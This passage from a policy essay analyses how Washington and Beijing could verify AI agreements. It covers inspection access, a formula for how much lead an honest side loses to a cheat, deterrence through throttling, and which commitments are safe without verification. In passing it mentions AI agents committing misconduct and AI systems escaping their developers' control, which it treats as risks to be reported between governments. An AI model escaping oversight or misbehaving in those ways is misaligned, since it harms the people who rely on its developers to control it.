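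The chip limit would not stop people from improving training methods, because much of that work needs only a few chips. The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or would undermine verification. Scher's later paper lists 28 ways to support such a ban. Auditors might work full-time inside AI companies, as American regulators have at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and AI systems might scan companies' code and report only suspected violations. Scher guesses that a ban backed by criminal penalties would cut the forbidden research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

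Washington and Beijing would lead the body that ran the agreement. Each could also collect and judge its own evidence, so neither would have to accept an international inspector's verdict on the other. This is sensible where trust is low, but it leaves open what happens when they reach different conclusions.

Verification would be hardest at the start of the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten, who compared this draft with seven other proposals, think governments could track new chips because so few factories make them. If governments did so, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Any chips a government held back then would stay outside the system. The number of existing chips grows every month, and improving methods will let smaller clusters do forbidden work, so a search in 2028 would be harder than one now.

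### Access that reassures and access that exposes

Inspectors who can check whether a data centre complies with an agreement can usually see much else. According to Daley's summary of their work, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem to explain why arms control is so rare. A government needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but that access may also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if each side can safely allow the least access that would satisfy the other.

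In 1963 Washington and Moscow failed to agree on how to police a ban on all nuclear tests. Early that year Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious places, but every visit would also give them a chance to spy. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could live with, and no technical expert had worked out either one. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed that August still allowed underground tests, which were the ones that would have required inspectors.

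How much an inspection reveals depends on what the inspectors are looking at. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter might make beer, vaccines or biological agents. Daley places AI between the two. A big cluster is easy to recognise, but it may serve customers, scientists and the armed forces at once. An inspector checking the size of one training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

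Baker and colleagues consider the location and ownership of chips much less sensitive than what they are used for, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. American export controls make location and ownership more sensitive between Washington and Beijing. A full list of China's chips would show American officials which ones had breached the controls, and might lead them to the smugglers. While the controls remain, Beijing therefore has a strong reason to refuse even a register, the quickest tool in Scher and Thiergart's table. American companies would worry more about their model weights and training methods, which a thief could use at once.

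Daley argues that better instruments can make agreement harder, because the software that spots a violation can also be used to draw other conclusions from the same data. If new equipment had let the Americans accept six inspections in 1963 instead of seven, but had also let them learn so much on each visit that Khrushchev would allow only one instead of three, the gap would have grown from four to five.

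A rival using AI might work out the timing of a laboratory's experiments from a series of routine compliance reports, especially by combining them with data on power use, hiring and publications. It could also store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. A government that feared this would hand over less, which would give the other side more doubts. Opponents of the agreement in the other country could then use those doubts to demand more access. These demands might sound purely technical, but they would add to the first government's fear.

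Daley shows how this could happen, but not how often it does. Satellites had the opposite effect in 1972, when they let each side count the other's missile launchers without entering its territory. Some proposed AI tools aim for something similar. A computer guarded by both governments could process a company's secrets and report only a pass or a fail. For work that needs human judgment, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report led by Ben Harack at Oxford, suggests physically isolating volunteer auditors, an idea Baker and colleagues take up. Daley wants any system to keep evidence of compliance separate from other information, and to let the inspected side check what the inspectors have collected and kept. Nobody yet knows whether that separation would hold against a determined government.

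The cost of monitoring could determine whether an agreement lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI that both countries join voluntarily. In the model, cooperation can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either country gains by cooperating. In one simulation, halving the cost of monitoring let the pause hold until about month 32. A government would probably weigh exposed secrets along with the expense, so monitoring tools that reveal less could matter as much as cheaper ones.

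The two countries could test such tools before they agree on any limit. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty later adopted many of them. Daley thinks two decades is too long for AI and proposes short rounds of testing, which might start as separate national or unofficial exercises. Five days after the Shenzhen summit, a group of Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), on how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust. They do not claim that the tools are ready, and say that finding arrangements both sides would accept will take more research and testing and the involvement of officials and companies.

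## What the honest side loses if the other cheats

No existing check would immediately catch cheating on an AI pledge, so a government that signs one needs to know how much it could lose before it notices a breach and reacts. The loss depends on how fast each side works and for how long.

### Pace, time and ground lost

Take one month of progress to be what a leading company achieves in a month of unrestricted work. One side's lead, L, is the number of months of progress by which it is ahead. A pledge to slow down sets an agreed pace, r, as a fraction of the unrestricted pace. A cheat secretly works at a faster pace, c, and so gains c − r months of progress on the honest side every month. It keeps gaining throughout the detection time and the response time, until the honest side has resumed the work it gave up:

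ground lost = (c − r) × (detection time + response time)

The lead runs out when the ground lost equals L, which takes L ÷ (c − r) months.

Suppose the United States is 6 months ahead, both countries agree to work at half pace, and China secretly works at 0.8 of the normal pace. China gains 0.3 months every month, so the American lead lasts 20 months. If both countries had agreed to stop completely and China secretly worked at the same 0.8 pace, the lead would last only 7.5 months.

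Complacency lengthens both the time a government takes to discover cheating and the time its companies then take to return to full speed. If an alert American government needed six months for the first and three for the second, it would lose 2.7 months of progress under the half-pace agreement, less than half its lead. If complacency doubled both times, it would lose 5.4 months, nearly all its lead. Under a complete stop, even the alert government would lose 7.2 months and fall behind. Inspections shorten the detection time, and readiness programmes like those of 1963 shorten the response time. The Soviet Union hid Biopreparat for more than 14 years, and no plausible lead in AI would survive cheating for that long.

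China has no lead to use up, so American cheating would leave it worse off from the first day. If China kept the half-pace agreement while American companies secretly worked at 0.8 of full pace, nine months of cheating would widen the American lead from 6 months to 8.7.

A half-pace agreement would need some way to set the pace. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power, that independent auditors check the disclosures, and that companies limit the share they use to make models more capable. Their example company starts at 64 per cent, and they consider a cap of 15 per cent. That cut would slow research less than proportionally. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that 3.5 times as much computing power makes research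 perhaps 1.9 times as fast, so speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power. At that rate, the example company's research would slow to a little under half its former pace.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, prefers setting a speed to pausing, because stopping and then resuming from a worse position looks like a blunder. The formula supports this preference where cheating is hard to see. It also shows why ordinary safety rules would give a cheating rival little advantage. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* guesses that the rules safety advocates want would affect the race by 1 or 2 per cent. If a rule cut the honest side's pace by 2 per cent, a rival that ignored it for a year would gain about a week.

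### How far ahead the United States is

Current estimates of the American lead range from about three months to nine. The lowest comes from published models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open-weight model's score on a common index and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so the date of the measurement can change the estimate by a month or more.

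The estimated gap also depends on the index used. Someone replying to Abu Baker (2026) in the LessWrong forum thread *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* pointed out that an American model had passed Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. A Mozilla report's estimate falls in between, at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

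In October, Jake Sullivan, the former national security adviser, put America's AI lead over China at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). The writer Dan Wang estimates six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution. In May, Anthropic thought the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models.

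The table shows how long leads of these sizes would last if the cheat worked at 0.8 of the normal pace.

| Estimate | Lead (months) | Lasts at half pace (months) | Lasts under a complete stop (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| Sullivan | 6 | 20 | 7.5 |
| Wang's upper figure | 9 | 30 | 11 |
| Anthropic's target | 12–24 | 40–80 | 15–30 |

None of these estimates shows how far ahead the most advanced unreleased models are. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a Chinese company could also be holding back its best model. A careful American negotiator would plan on three months.

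### How fast a cheat could go

The cheating side's pace is harder to estimate than the lead. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times China's computing power for AI, while Wang estimates about seven. Parrack also estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, and the 1.9-fold difference in research speed is based on that ratio. At that difference, a Chinese company working alone at full speed would move at about 53% of the full American pace. If American companies slowed to half pace, it would gain almost nothing on them, and a 6-month American lead would probably outlast the agreement. If they stopped completely, it would erase that lead in a little over 11 months.

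But Chinese companies have not been falling behind nearly as fast as this implies. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, by Raschka's measure, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. So their pace has been close to the American one or above it, at least on this index.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese companies achieve with their own chips, staff and data from what they get from the United States. The American part includes smuggled chips, espionage and distillation of American models. They pay most attention to distillation because it may contribute a lot and should be comparatively easy to stop.

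Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and less worth stealing. If they are right, a lower r would also lower c, and a cheat would gain less than the example suggests. Beijing could make up some of the difference by pooling its chips in one project, though a project that large would be harder to hide.

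Theft is a separate danger. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can steal a finished model, because the rival could then close the gap overnight, however fast American companies were moving. That is a good reason to protect those companies from spies, but not to refuse a pledge, since China could steal a model without one.

### When progress speeds up

Both r and c are fractions of the normal pace, and the normal pace has risen. The independent evaluator METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the figure ranged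 from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Outsiders cannot check that share because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

If the normal pace doubles and the capability lead stays the same size, both times in the example halve. The 6-month lead then lasts 10 months at half pace and 3.75 months under a complete stop. Raschka's three months need no correction, because three calendar months at the doubled pace contain as much progress as six at the old one. Further acceleration would shorten the times again.

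The example also assumes that the cheat's pace stays constant, which is doubtful if the forbidden work is using AI to speed up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how the gains could compound, with each better model helping to build the next one sooner. If the cheat started at 0.8 and doubled its pace over each year, while the honest side stayed at 0.5, the 6-month lead would last about 10 months instead of 20. Late detection would be especially damaging, since the cheat would gain more each month than the month before.

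Cotra also says compounding is held back because new ideas get harder to find and researchers need computing power to test them. Doubling overall progress may therefore have required making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR nonetheless saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. A shortage of computing power would slow a secret project with few chips sooner than it would slow Anthropic.

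### When signing pays

Whether to accept the risk of being cheated depends on how much a kept pledge is worth. Let B be what a government gains if both sides comply, and K what it loses if the other side cheats, both compared with having no pledge. If the chance of cheating is p, the expected result of signing is (1 − p) × B − p × K. This is above zero when

p < B ÷ (B + K)

| Loss if cheated, compared with gain if kept | Signing pays if the chance of cheating is below |
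|---|---|
| Half as large | 67 per cent |
| Equal | 50 per cent |
| 3 times as large | 25 per cent |
| 9 times as large | 10 per cent |
| 99 times as large | 1 per cent |

If there is a 24 per cent chance that all four premises of the case against trusting a pledge are true, signing is worthwhile as long as the loss from being cheated is less than about 3.2 times the gain from a successful pledge. Someone who thinks losing the AI race would do a hundred times as much harm as a successful pledge would do good should refuse to sign at almost any realistic chance of cheating.

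Most breaches, however, would cause less than the full loss K. Suppose the honest side loses 9 times the gain if it doesn't notice the cheating in time and half the gain if it does. If it catches four breaches in five, its average loss per breach is 2.2 times the gain, and signing is worthwhile up to a 31 per cent chance of cheating rather than 10 per cent.

### What the cheat expects to win

The chance of cheating depends partly on what the other side thinks it would gain. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model this for an agreement that relies on AI chips with a built-in processor, which could prove what the chips had done or stop them from breaking the rules. Two rival blocs each get a value of 1 from keeping the agreement. Winning an unrestricted race is worth U(W). Losing it is worth nothing, and so is a catastrophe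 that harms both. If one bloc cheats, the other abandons the agreement when it finds out, and the race begins. P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and P(W | D) is the chance that the bloc that cheated first would win it. Cheating does not pay as long as

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1

Aarne and Petrie set U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1, so a bloc would need better than a 74 per cent chance of winning before cheating made sense. They think quick detection would keep the chance much closer to 50 per cent. The inequality also implies that if the risk of catastrophe were above one third, cheating would not make sense even for a bloc that was sure to beat its rival.

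The result depends heavily on the value of winning. A 56 per cent chance would be enough to justify cheating if U(W) were 2, and a 37 per cent chance if it were 3. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise between governments that mostly want to keep what they have, for which U(W) is near 1, and governments that value every extra resource equally, for which it is between 2 and 10. They based the 10 per cent risk partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Leaders in Beijing and Washington would act on their own beliefs about the danger, and a leader who dismissed it would find cheating more attractive.

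Treating defeat as no better than catastrophe also makes the agreement look more stable, because failed cheating is then ruinous. If losing the race were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the chance of success needed to justify cheating would fall from 74 to 61 per cent.

The same reasoning applies to joining. Aarne and Petrie's main figures imply that a country with an 80 per cent chance of winning an open race would narrowly prefer to race. It would prefer to join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 per cent. They suggest that the country behind could offer concessions to persuade the leading country to join.

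Chips that enforced the rules would make cheating harder but could make a successful breach worse. If one side got around the restrictions, the other side's chips would still be restricted, so the honest side would take longer to respond. Under an agreement that only monitored chips, the honest side could switch its own chips back to forbidden work at once. But everyone else could do the same, so the agreement might collapse into a sudden and dangerous race.

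### Throttling as a threat

A government can also discourage cheating by threatening to punish it. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. The essay's subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, suggests that Washington would refrain from throttling China if China agreed to a common pace.

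The same threat could deter a breach once a deal existed. Suppose a side would gain G by cheating undetected, and the honest side would detect the cheating with probability d and then impose a penalty F. Cheating would leave the cheater worse off on average if d × F is greater than (1 − d) × G. The penalty must exceed the gain if the honest side detects half of all breaches, and three times the gain if it detects a quarter. If it detects four fifths, a penalty just over a quarter of the gain is enough. With better detection, a government can therefore deter cheating with smaller, more believable threats.

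Washington has already restricted many of the chips it could threaten to withhold. It could still cut off the sales it allows, such as Nvidia's H200, or reduce other trade. But a ban on new chips would not switch off those already in Chinese data centres, so China could go on gaining from cheating for months after the punishment began. Beijing could answer by restricting rare earths again. Carrying out American threats would then do more harm to the United States, but China would also have a way to punish American cheating.

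### Whether a small lead is decisive

These calculations do not measure how much harm a lost month of progress does. Amodei argued in September that a Chinese lead could let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but says that Amodei asserts this danger more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks whether an advantage works outside a benchmark, could defeat the other side's countermeasures, could be used at scale, and would outlast the next model release. Drones also need minerals, factories and trained units, which a better model does not supply by itself.

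Bauschard's objection is strong for weapons that a country has to build and weaker for cyberattacks, which need little beyond software. Anthropic says its Mythos Preview model helped Firefox's developers fix more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, China's hackers might have found those flaws before they were fixed. A few months' lead could allow great damage, although the advantage would shrink as defenders fixed the flaws.

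Anthropic also argues that a government could field new military capabilities in weeks. But it rejects the idea that one side can win the AI race for good, and accepts that a country with slightly weaker models could gain an advantage by adopting them faster. According to JPMorganChase, the United States is betting that the most capable models will bring an unassailable advantage, while China is betting on wide adoption and on building AI into physical systems.

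The disagreement depends largely on whether AI will soon speed up its own development so much that a rival could never close a gap of a few months. Goldstein and Salib wrote in Lawfare in 2025 that second place could mean annihilation in a war against an opponent with unassailable military dominance. If a small lead could grow into that kind of dominance, K is enormous and very few unverified limits would be worth signing. Otherwise, the honest side would have time to recover. Parrack's estimate of research speeds implies that American companies could regain 2.7 months of lost progress in about six months of full-speed work. He argues that even if Chinese models caught up, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers as China.

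### The cost of racing without a pact

Refusing to sign also has drawbacks. Parrack lists failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release that have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and notes that the company has told more than 100 organisations about misconduct by its AI agents. A steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks, and it would give American companies time to protect their models from foreign spies. Parrack starts from the assumption that slowing down is wise on safety grounds, so his paper is better evidence on the downsides of slowing down than on whether it is needed.

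Racing could also make conflict more likely. Bauschard cites FP Analytics' warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AI as capable as people across most kinds of work, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Anthropic wants a large American lead, partly because it thinks a close race pushes companies to release models without enough testing, but Beijing could see that lead as a reason to act before it is too late.

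Slowing down would give American companies more time to test their systems and secure their laboratories even if Beijing were cheating. Those benefits raise B and also reduce K, because a government that was cheated would still have gained something. If they raised B from 1 to 2 and cut K from 9 to 6, signing would be worthwhile up to a 25 per cent chance of cheating instead of 10.

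## Which AI commitments are safe without verification

Most of the loss from being cheated comes from promises to slow down, because the honest side gives up progress while the cheat keeps working. Many other promises on AI would slow nobody, so Washington and Beijing could make some of them long before they had inspectors or secure chips. A government can sort them by asking four questions:

1. Would we keep this pledge alone, even if the other side broke it?
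2. Would a breach show itself in time for us to respond?
3. How far behind would a secret breach put us?
4. Does the pledge tempt us to drop something that protects us?

A self-enforcing commitment is one a state would keep in its own interest, whatever the other side did. The state gives up nothing extra by signing, and if a rival cheats, it is no worse off than it would have been without the pledge. Soviet cheating on the biological weapons ban did the United States little harm, mainly because Nixon had already given up the weapons.

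A pledge that a government would not keep unless its rival did the same can be safe without verification only if a breach would soon be discovered or the cheater would gain little. The temptation to drop a protection matters in every case, because even a promise given for nothing in return does harm if the government receiving it stops watching its rival because of it. Beijing faces the same questions but may answer them differently, since it has no lead in AI to make a loss easier to bear.

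### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington and Moscow had no quick way to reach each other. According to Lawfare, Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin recalled that his embassy gave its telegrams to a messenger and could only pray that he would not stop to chat with a girl on the way.

On 20 June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link between their capitals. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) deals almost entirely with practical details. Each government had to keep the line working on its own territory and deliver messages promptly to its leader. They exchanged teleprinters so each could print the other's alphabet, and divided the cost of a cable that ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. They did not list the emergencies in which they would use the line. An American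 working paper had argued in December 1962 that such a list seemed neither necessary nor desirable.

The Washington–Moscow hotline was safe without verification because neither side gave up anything it would need if the other stayed silent or lied. The United States used it in the 1967 Arab–Israeli war to prevent misunderstanding about the movements of American ships. In December 1979 Jimmy Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for Soviet troops, though those troops had just killed the Afghan president. The lie did little harm because American intelligence had been watching the invasion.

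In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, the former American diplomat Kimmel warns that an AI hotline could go unanswered, as the US–China defence line did during the 2023 balloon incident.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the American and Soviet navies signed in May 1972, was safe without inspectors because crews could see violations themselves. It forbade ships and aircraft to simulate attacks on each other's vessels, for example by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at them, according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. Harassment could be useful, so neither navy would necessarily have stopped on its own. At American insistence, the agreement set no rules for encounters between submarines, which are much harder to observe.

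Under the Incidents at Sea (INCSEA) agreement, the American and Soviet navies met every year to go through each other's complaints. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) reports that incidents fell substantially in the first decade. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, Soviet ships interfered with the American and Japanese recovery operation. Washington protested under the agreement, and the interference stopped. Navy Secretary John Lehman said that year that American pilots, too, had changed how they approached Soviet bombers after Soviet officers raised concerns, according to *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022). The American and Russian navies were still holding the annual meeting in 2021, according to *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (U.S. Navy, 2021).

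### Commitments that pass

The United States would keep humans in control of nuclear launch even if China did not. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review said that it would keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons, two years before Biden and Xi affirmed human control in Lima. China has an equally strong reason not to let a software error start a nuclear war.

A country that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may be tempted to automate retaliation. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, which could let a small crew in a bunker order a retaliatory launch if the leadership went silent, but even that system kept people in the chain. If China secretly removed people from its own launch chain, Washington would probably not find out, and the danger of an accidental war would rise. But that danger would be the same without a pledge to keep humans in control, and the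 pledge would not have put American companies or forces at a disadvantage.

**Notice of AI incidents.** If an AI system escapes its developer's control, each government wants the other to know that the escape is not a deliberate attack. Terrorists or criminals could also disguise an attack on one country to look as if it came from the other, Kyle Chan writes in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.

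Governments will still be tempted to hide embarrassing accidents. If an accident damaged networks in the other country, the breach would often become apparent, although the victim might not know the cause of the damage. If the accident stayed inside a laboratory, the other government would be no worse informed than it would be without the pledge. The danger is treating silence as proof that nothing has happened. American agencies should check each Chinese report and keep looking for accidents when China reports none.

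A duty to report needs a threshold, so the missing definition of an "incident" matters more here than it did for the hotline, which can work without one. The two governments were still developing the channel in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

AI may help people design DNA sequences that would make a virus more lethal or contagious. Companies that make DNA to order for laboratories can screen orders by comparing each sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and checking who the customer is. Neither China nor the United States requires this by law, but ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, says that firms with about 80 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis capacity already do it voluntarily, including China's GenScript and a subsidiary of the Chinese company BGI.

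Each government has reason to require screening of DNA orders whatever the other does, because neither wants another pandemic. The cost falls mainly on DNA companies, not AI developers, and ordering DNA takes only days of the years needed to develop a drug. Outsiders could also detect some breaches. Reporters have exposed suppliers that shipped fragments of dangerous pathogens with little scrutiny, and a government could place test orders.

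A buyer could evade screening by splitting an order among several companies or by making the DNA on a benchtop machine. Screening also would not stop a government from making DNA in its own laboratories, so it offers no protection against another Biopreparat. Washington would therefore still need to prepare for pandemics and watch for state weapons programmes.

A pledge to protect model weights from theft is safe without verification. A company would protect its weights anyway, because it would lose much of what it spent on training if a rival stole them. The Institute for Progress thinks well-resourced states can steal weights today. It cites estimates of $37 million to $50 million for a small secure data centre to prove the concept, and $277 million to $345 million for a full-scale one. The US government should pay for that security whatever China promises.

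If Beijing promised to secure Chinese model weights and then neglected to, a criminal group might steal a Chinese model, but American companies would not fall behind. The promise would also cover few Chinese systems, because Chinese companies publish the weights of most of their models. A promise not to steal the other side's weights would be much riskier to trust. It would resemble the 2015 hacking pledge, and an American company that relaxed its security because of it could have its most valuable model stolen overnight.

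**Sharing safety-test methods.** In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), an accidental Soviet launch would have hurt Americans too, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets.

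Washington could share general methods for testing AI models without verifying that Beijing did the same. American companies and government institutes already publish many of these methods, so Washington would lose little if Beijing held its own back. But some tests contain secrets. For example, a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may draw on classified knowledge of such weapons.

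Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of joint safety work by asking whether each would advance AI in general, help the rival more, leak sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to cause harm. They judged that cooperating on written protocols and verification research would be easier than cooperating on shared infrastructure or model evaluations. Each side would be tempted to accept the other's test results as well as its methods, even though a government could submit a weaker model and withhold the dangerous one.

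### Commitments that depend on their terms

A pledge to keep humans involved in military AI decisions is safe to trust without verification only if it is loose or narrow. Commanders generally want to control their weapons, so both armed forces would keep a promise as vague as Scott Bessent's loosest description of the Shenzhen agreement. A strict rule that an officer must approve every target would be harder to keep, because jamming can cut a drone off from its operator and a side that lets its weapons choose targets may react faster.

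Washington might discover a breach of the strict rule only in battle, when American units would be waiting for approval while Chinese ones were not. The rule might also lead the Pentagon to neglect autonomous weapons and defences against them. A promise limited to strikes that commanders plan hours in advance would avoid most of these risks, because requiring an officer's approval would add almost no delay.

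Declaring large training runs would not slow anyone down, so a false Chinese declaration would not directly put American companies behind. But Beijing would learn about American projects while hiding its own. Washington would not declare its companies' runs to Beijing unilaterally, and satellite images would probably reveal only the biggest secret sites.

The safest declarations would be coarse, such as the number of training runs above a high threshold in the past year, without dates or sites. Either side could stop making them at once if it suspected the other of cheating. The main risk would be that an intelligence agency treats the declarations as a substitute for its own work.

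### Limits on training and on AI research

A limit on training, or on research done by AI systems, is unsafe without verification on every count. Baker and colleagues point out that a state that held back alone could weaken its own industry and still face the same hazards from other countries' systems. A secret breach could be hard to detect and, during a complete stop, could erase a six-month American lead within nine months. The side that complied would also be tempted to let its specialists leave and use their chips for something else, so it would take longer to respond.

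A narrow ban on AI systems that design their successors without human direction would come closer to being safe without verification if both governments feared such systems. Even so, Scher and Thiergart see a "substantial risk of defection" from agreements on AI development.

| Commitment | Would we keep it alone? | Would a breach show in time? | Ground lost to a secret breach | Temptation to resist | Safe without verification? |
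|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | Yes | No | Almost none | Less watching for automated launch | Yes |
| Human involvement in military AI decisions | Only if loose or narrow | Perhaps only in war | Little in peace; perhaps much in war | Neglecting autonomous defences | Only if loose or narrow |
| Notice of AI incidents | Partly | Often, if damage crosses the border | None | Treating silence as good news | Yes |
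| Screening of DNA orders | Yes | Partly, through test orders | None | Neglecting pandemic defences | Yes |
| Protecting model weights | Yes | Rarely | None | Relying on a promise not to steal | Yes |
| Sharing safety-test methods | Yes, if general | No | Little, unless the tests contain secrets | Trusting the other side's results | Yes, if general |
| Declaring large training runs | No | Only for the biggest sites | No progress, but some secrets | Relying on declarations instead of intelligence | Only if coarse |
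| Limits on training or AI-run research | No | Unlikely | Possibly the whole lead | Losing the ability to restart | No |

### Proposals for narrow cooperation

A commitment can be safe and still be hard to negotiate. Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with China, and a second group of experts who take part in unofficial dialogues, to rate twelve possible topics. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks, nuclear risk and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The second group was more hopeful about nearly every topic.

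When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, the leading topics also included AI help in making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and risks from terrorists and criminals. The respondents were Kimmel's contacts and people they recommended, so the scores are only a rough guide.

The four questions support the R Street Institute's advice to keep talking and to set up crisis channels like the Cold War hotline. They do not support its unqualified trust in voluntary norms or its rejection of all binding commitments, because the harm a breach would do matters more than whether a commitment is legally binding. For example, a binding treaty on DNA screening would be safe, but a voluntary norm against AI-run AI research would be dangerous if American companies followed it and Chinese companies did not.

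The exchanges without concessions that Brookings recommends fit the sorting well, since each government does only what it would do alone. Two months before that proposal, the same researchers, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), went further in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. They suggested exchanging the best methods for deliberately attacking models to test whether they would help someone make biological or chemical weapons. The general procedure is probably safe to share, but the test questions and answers may not be.

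The Chinese proposals also start small. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) suggests that relevant agencies in each country name emergency contacts for AI. Xiao, who helps run the Tsinghua centre behind the dialogue with Brookings, thinks the contacts could grow into a more formal crisis system. Naming contacts would cost almost nothing, and each side would learn something if a message went unanswered.

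Xiao also suggests a voluntary list of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. The list resembles the Incidents at Sea Agreement but lacks its main advantage, which is that a ship's captain can see which navy is pointing a gun. The victim of a cyberattack may take months to work out who did it. Each government would also be tempted to carry on spying. Washington could sign such a list as a statement of principle, but no utility or hospital should relax its defences because of it.

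Chan's essay recommends common safety guidelines for models, so that a criminal cannot switch to the country with weaker rules. It also recommends sharing limited information about people who try to misuse models. Michael O'Hanlon, also writing in the Brookings collection, supports both ideas and suggests screening people who want to use advanced DNA synthesis tools. Goldsmith, in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, would allow some exchange of intelligence with China on biological threats. Such exchanges are safe if each side shares selectively and checks what it receives. Otherwise a false tip could send investigators after an innocent person, or a true one could reveal how an agency obtained it.

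ChinaTalk's case for DNA screening draws a distinction similar to the one between self-enforcing and other pledges. In "contingent" cooperation, each side acts only because the other does, and cheating hurts the honest side. In "demonstrated" cooperation, each side does something it wants to do anyway and publishes evidence of it. The two governments could report how many companies have passed an outside check, or how many orders have been screened. ChinaTalk would keep the subject away from the Biological Weapons Convention, where it might get caught up in old disputes about inspections.

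The Institute for Progress comes closest to sorting commitments by whether they need verification. It favours policies that would be worthwhile even if the feared risks never appeared and that would not penalise the more cautious country. It wants the two countries to use their new dialogue to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for managing rapid advances in AI. The guidelines would be safe without verification if they were only advice, but if they told companies to stop certain research at a threshold, they would be a limit and would need verification first.

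The institute also wants tighter chip controls to extend the American lead, which it puts at about eight months. A longer lead would make the United States better able to withstand cheating. But Xiao asks governments to avoid new sanctions and technology restrictions just before a dialogue, and Beijing might refuse even harmless commitments if the controls kept tightening.

### Whether harmless pledges lead to dangerous ones

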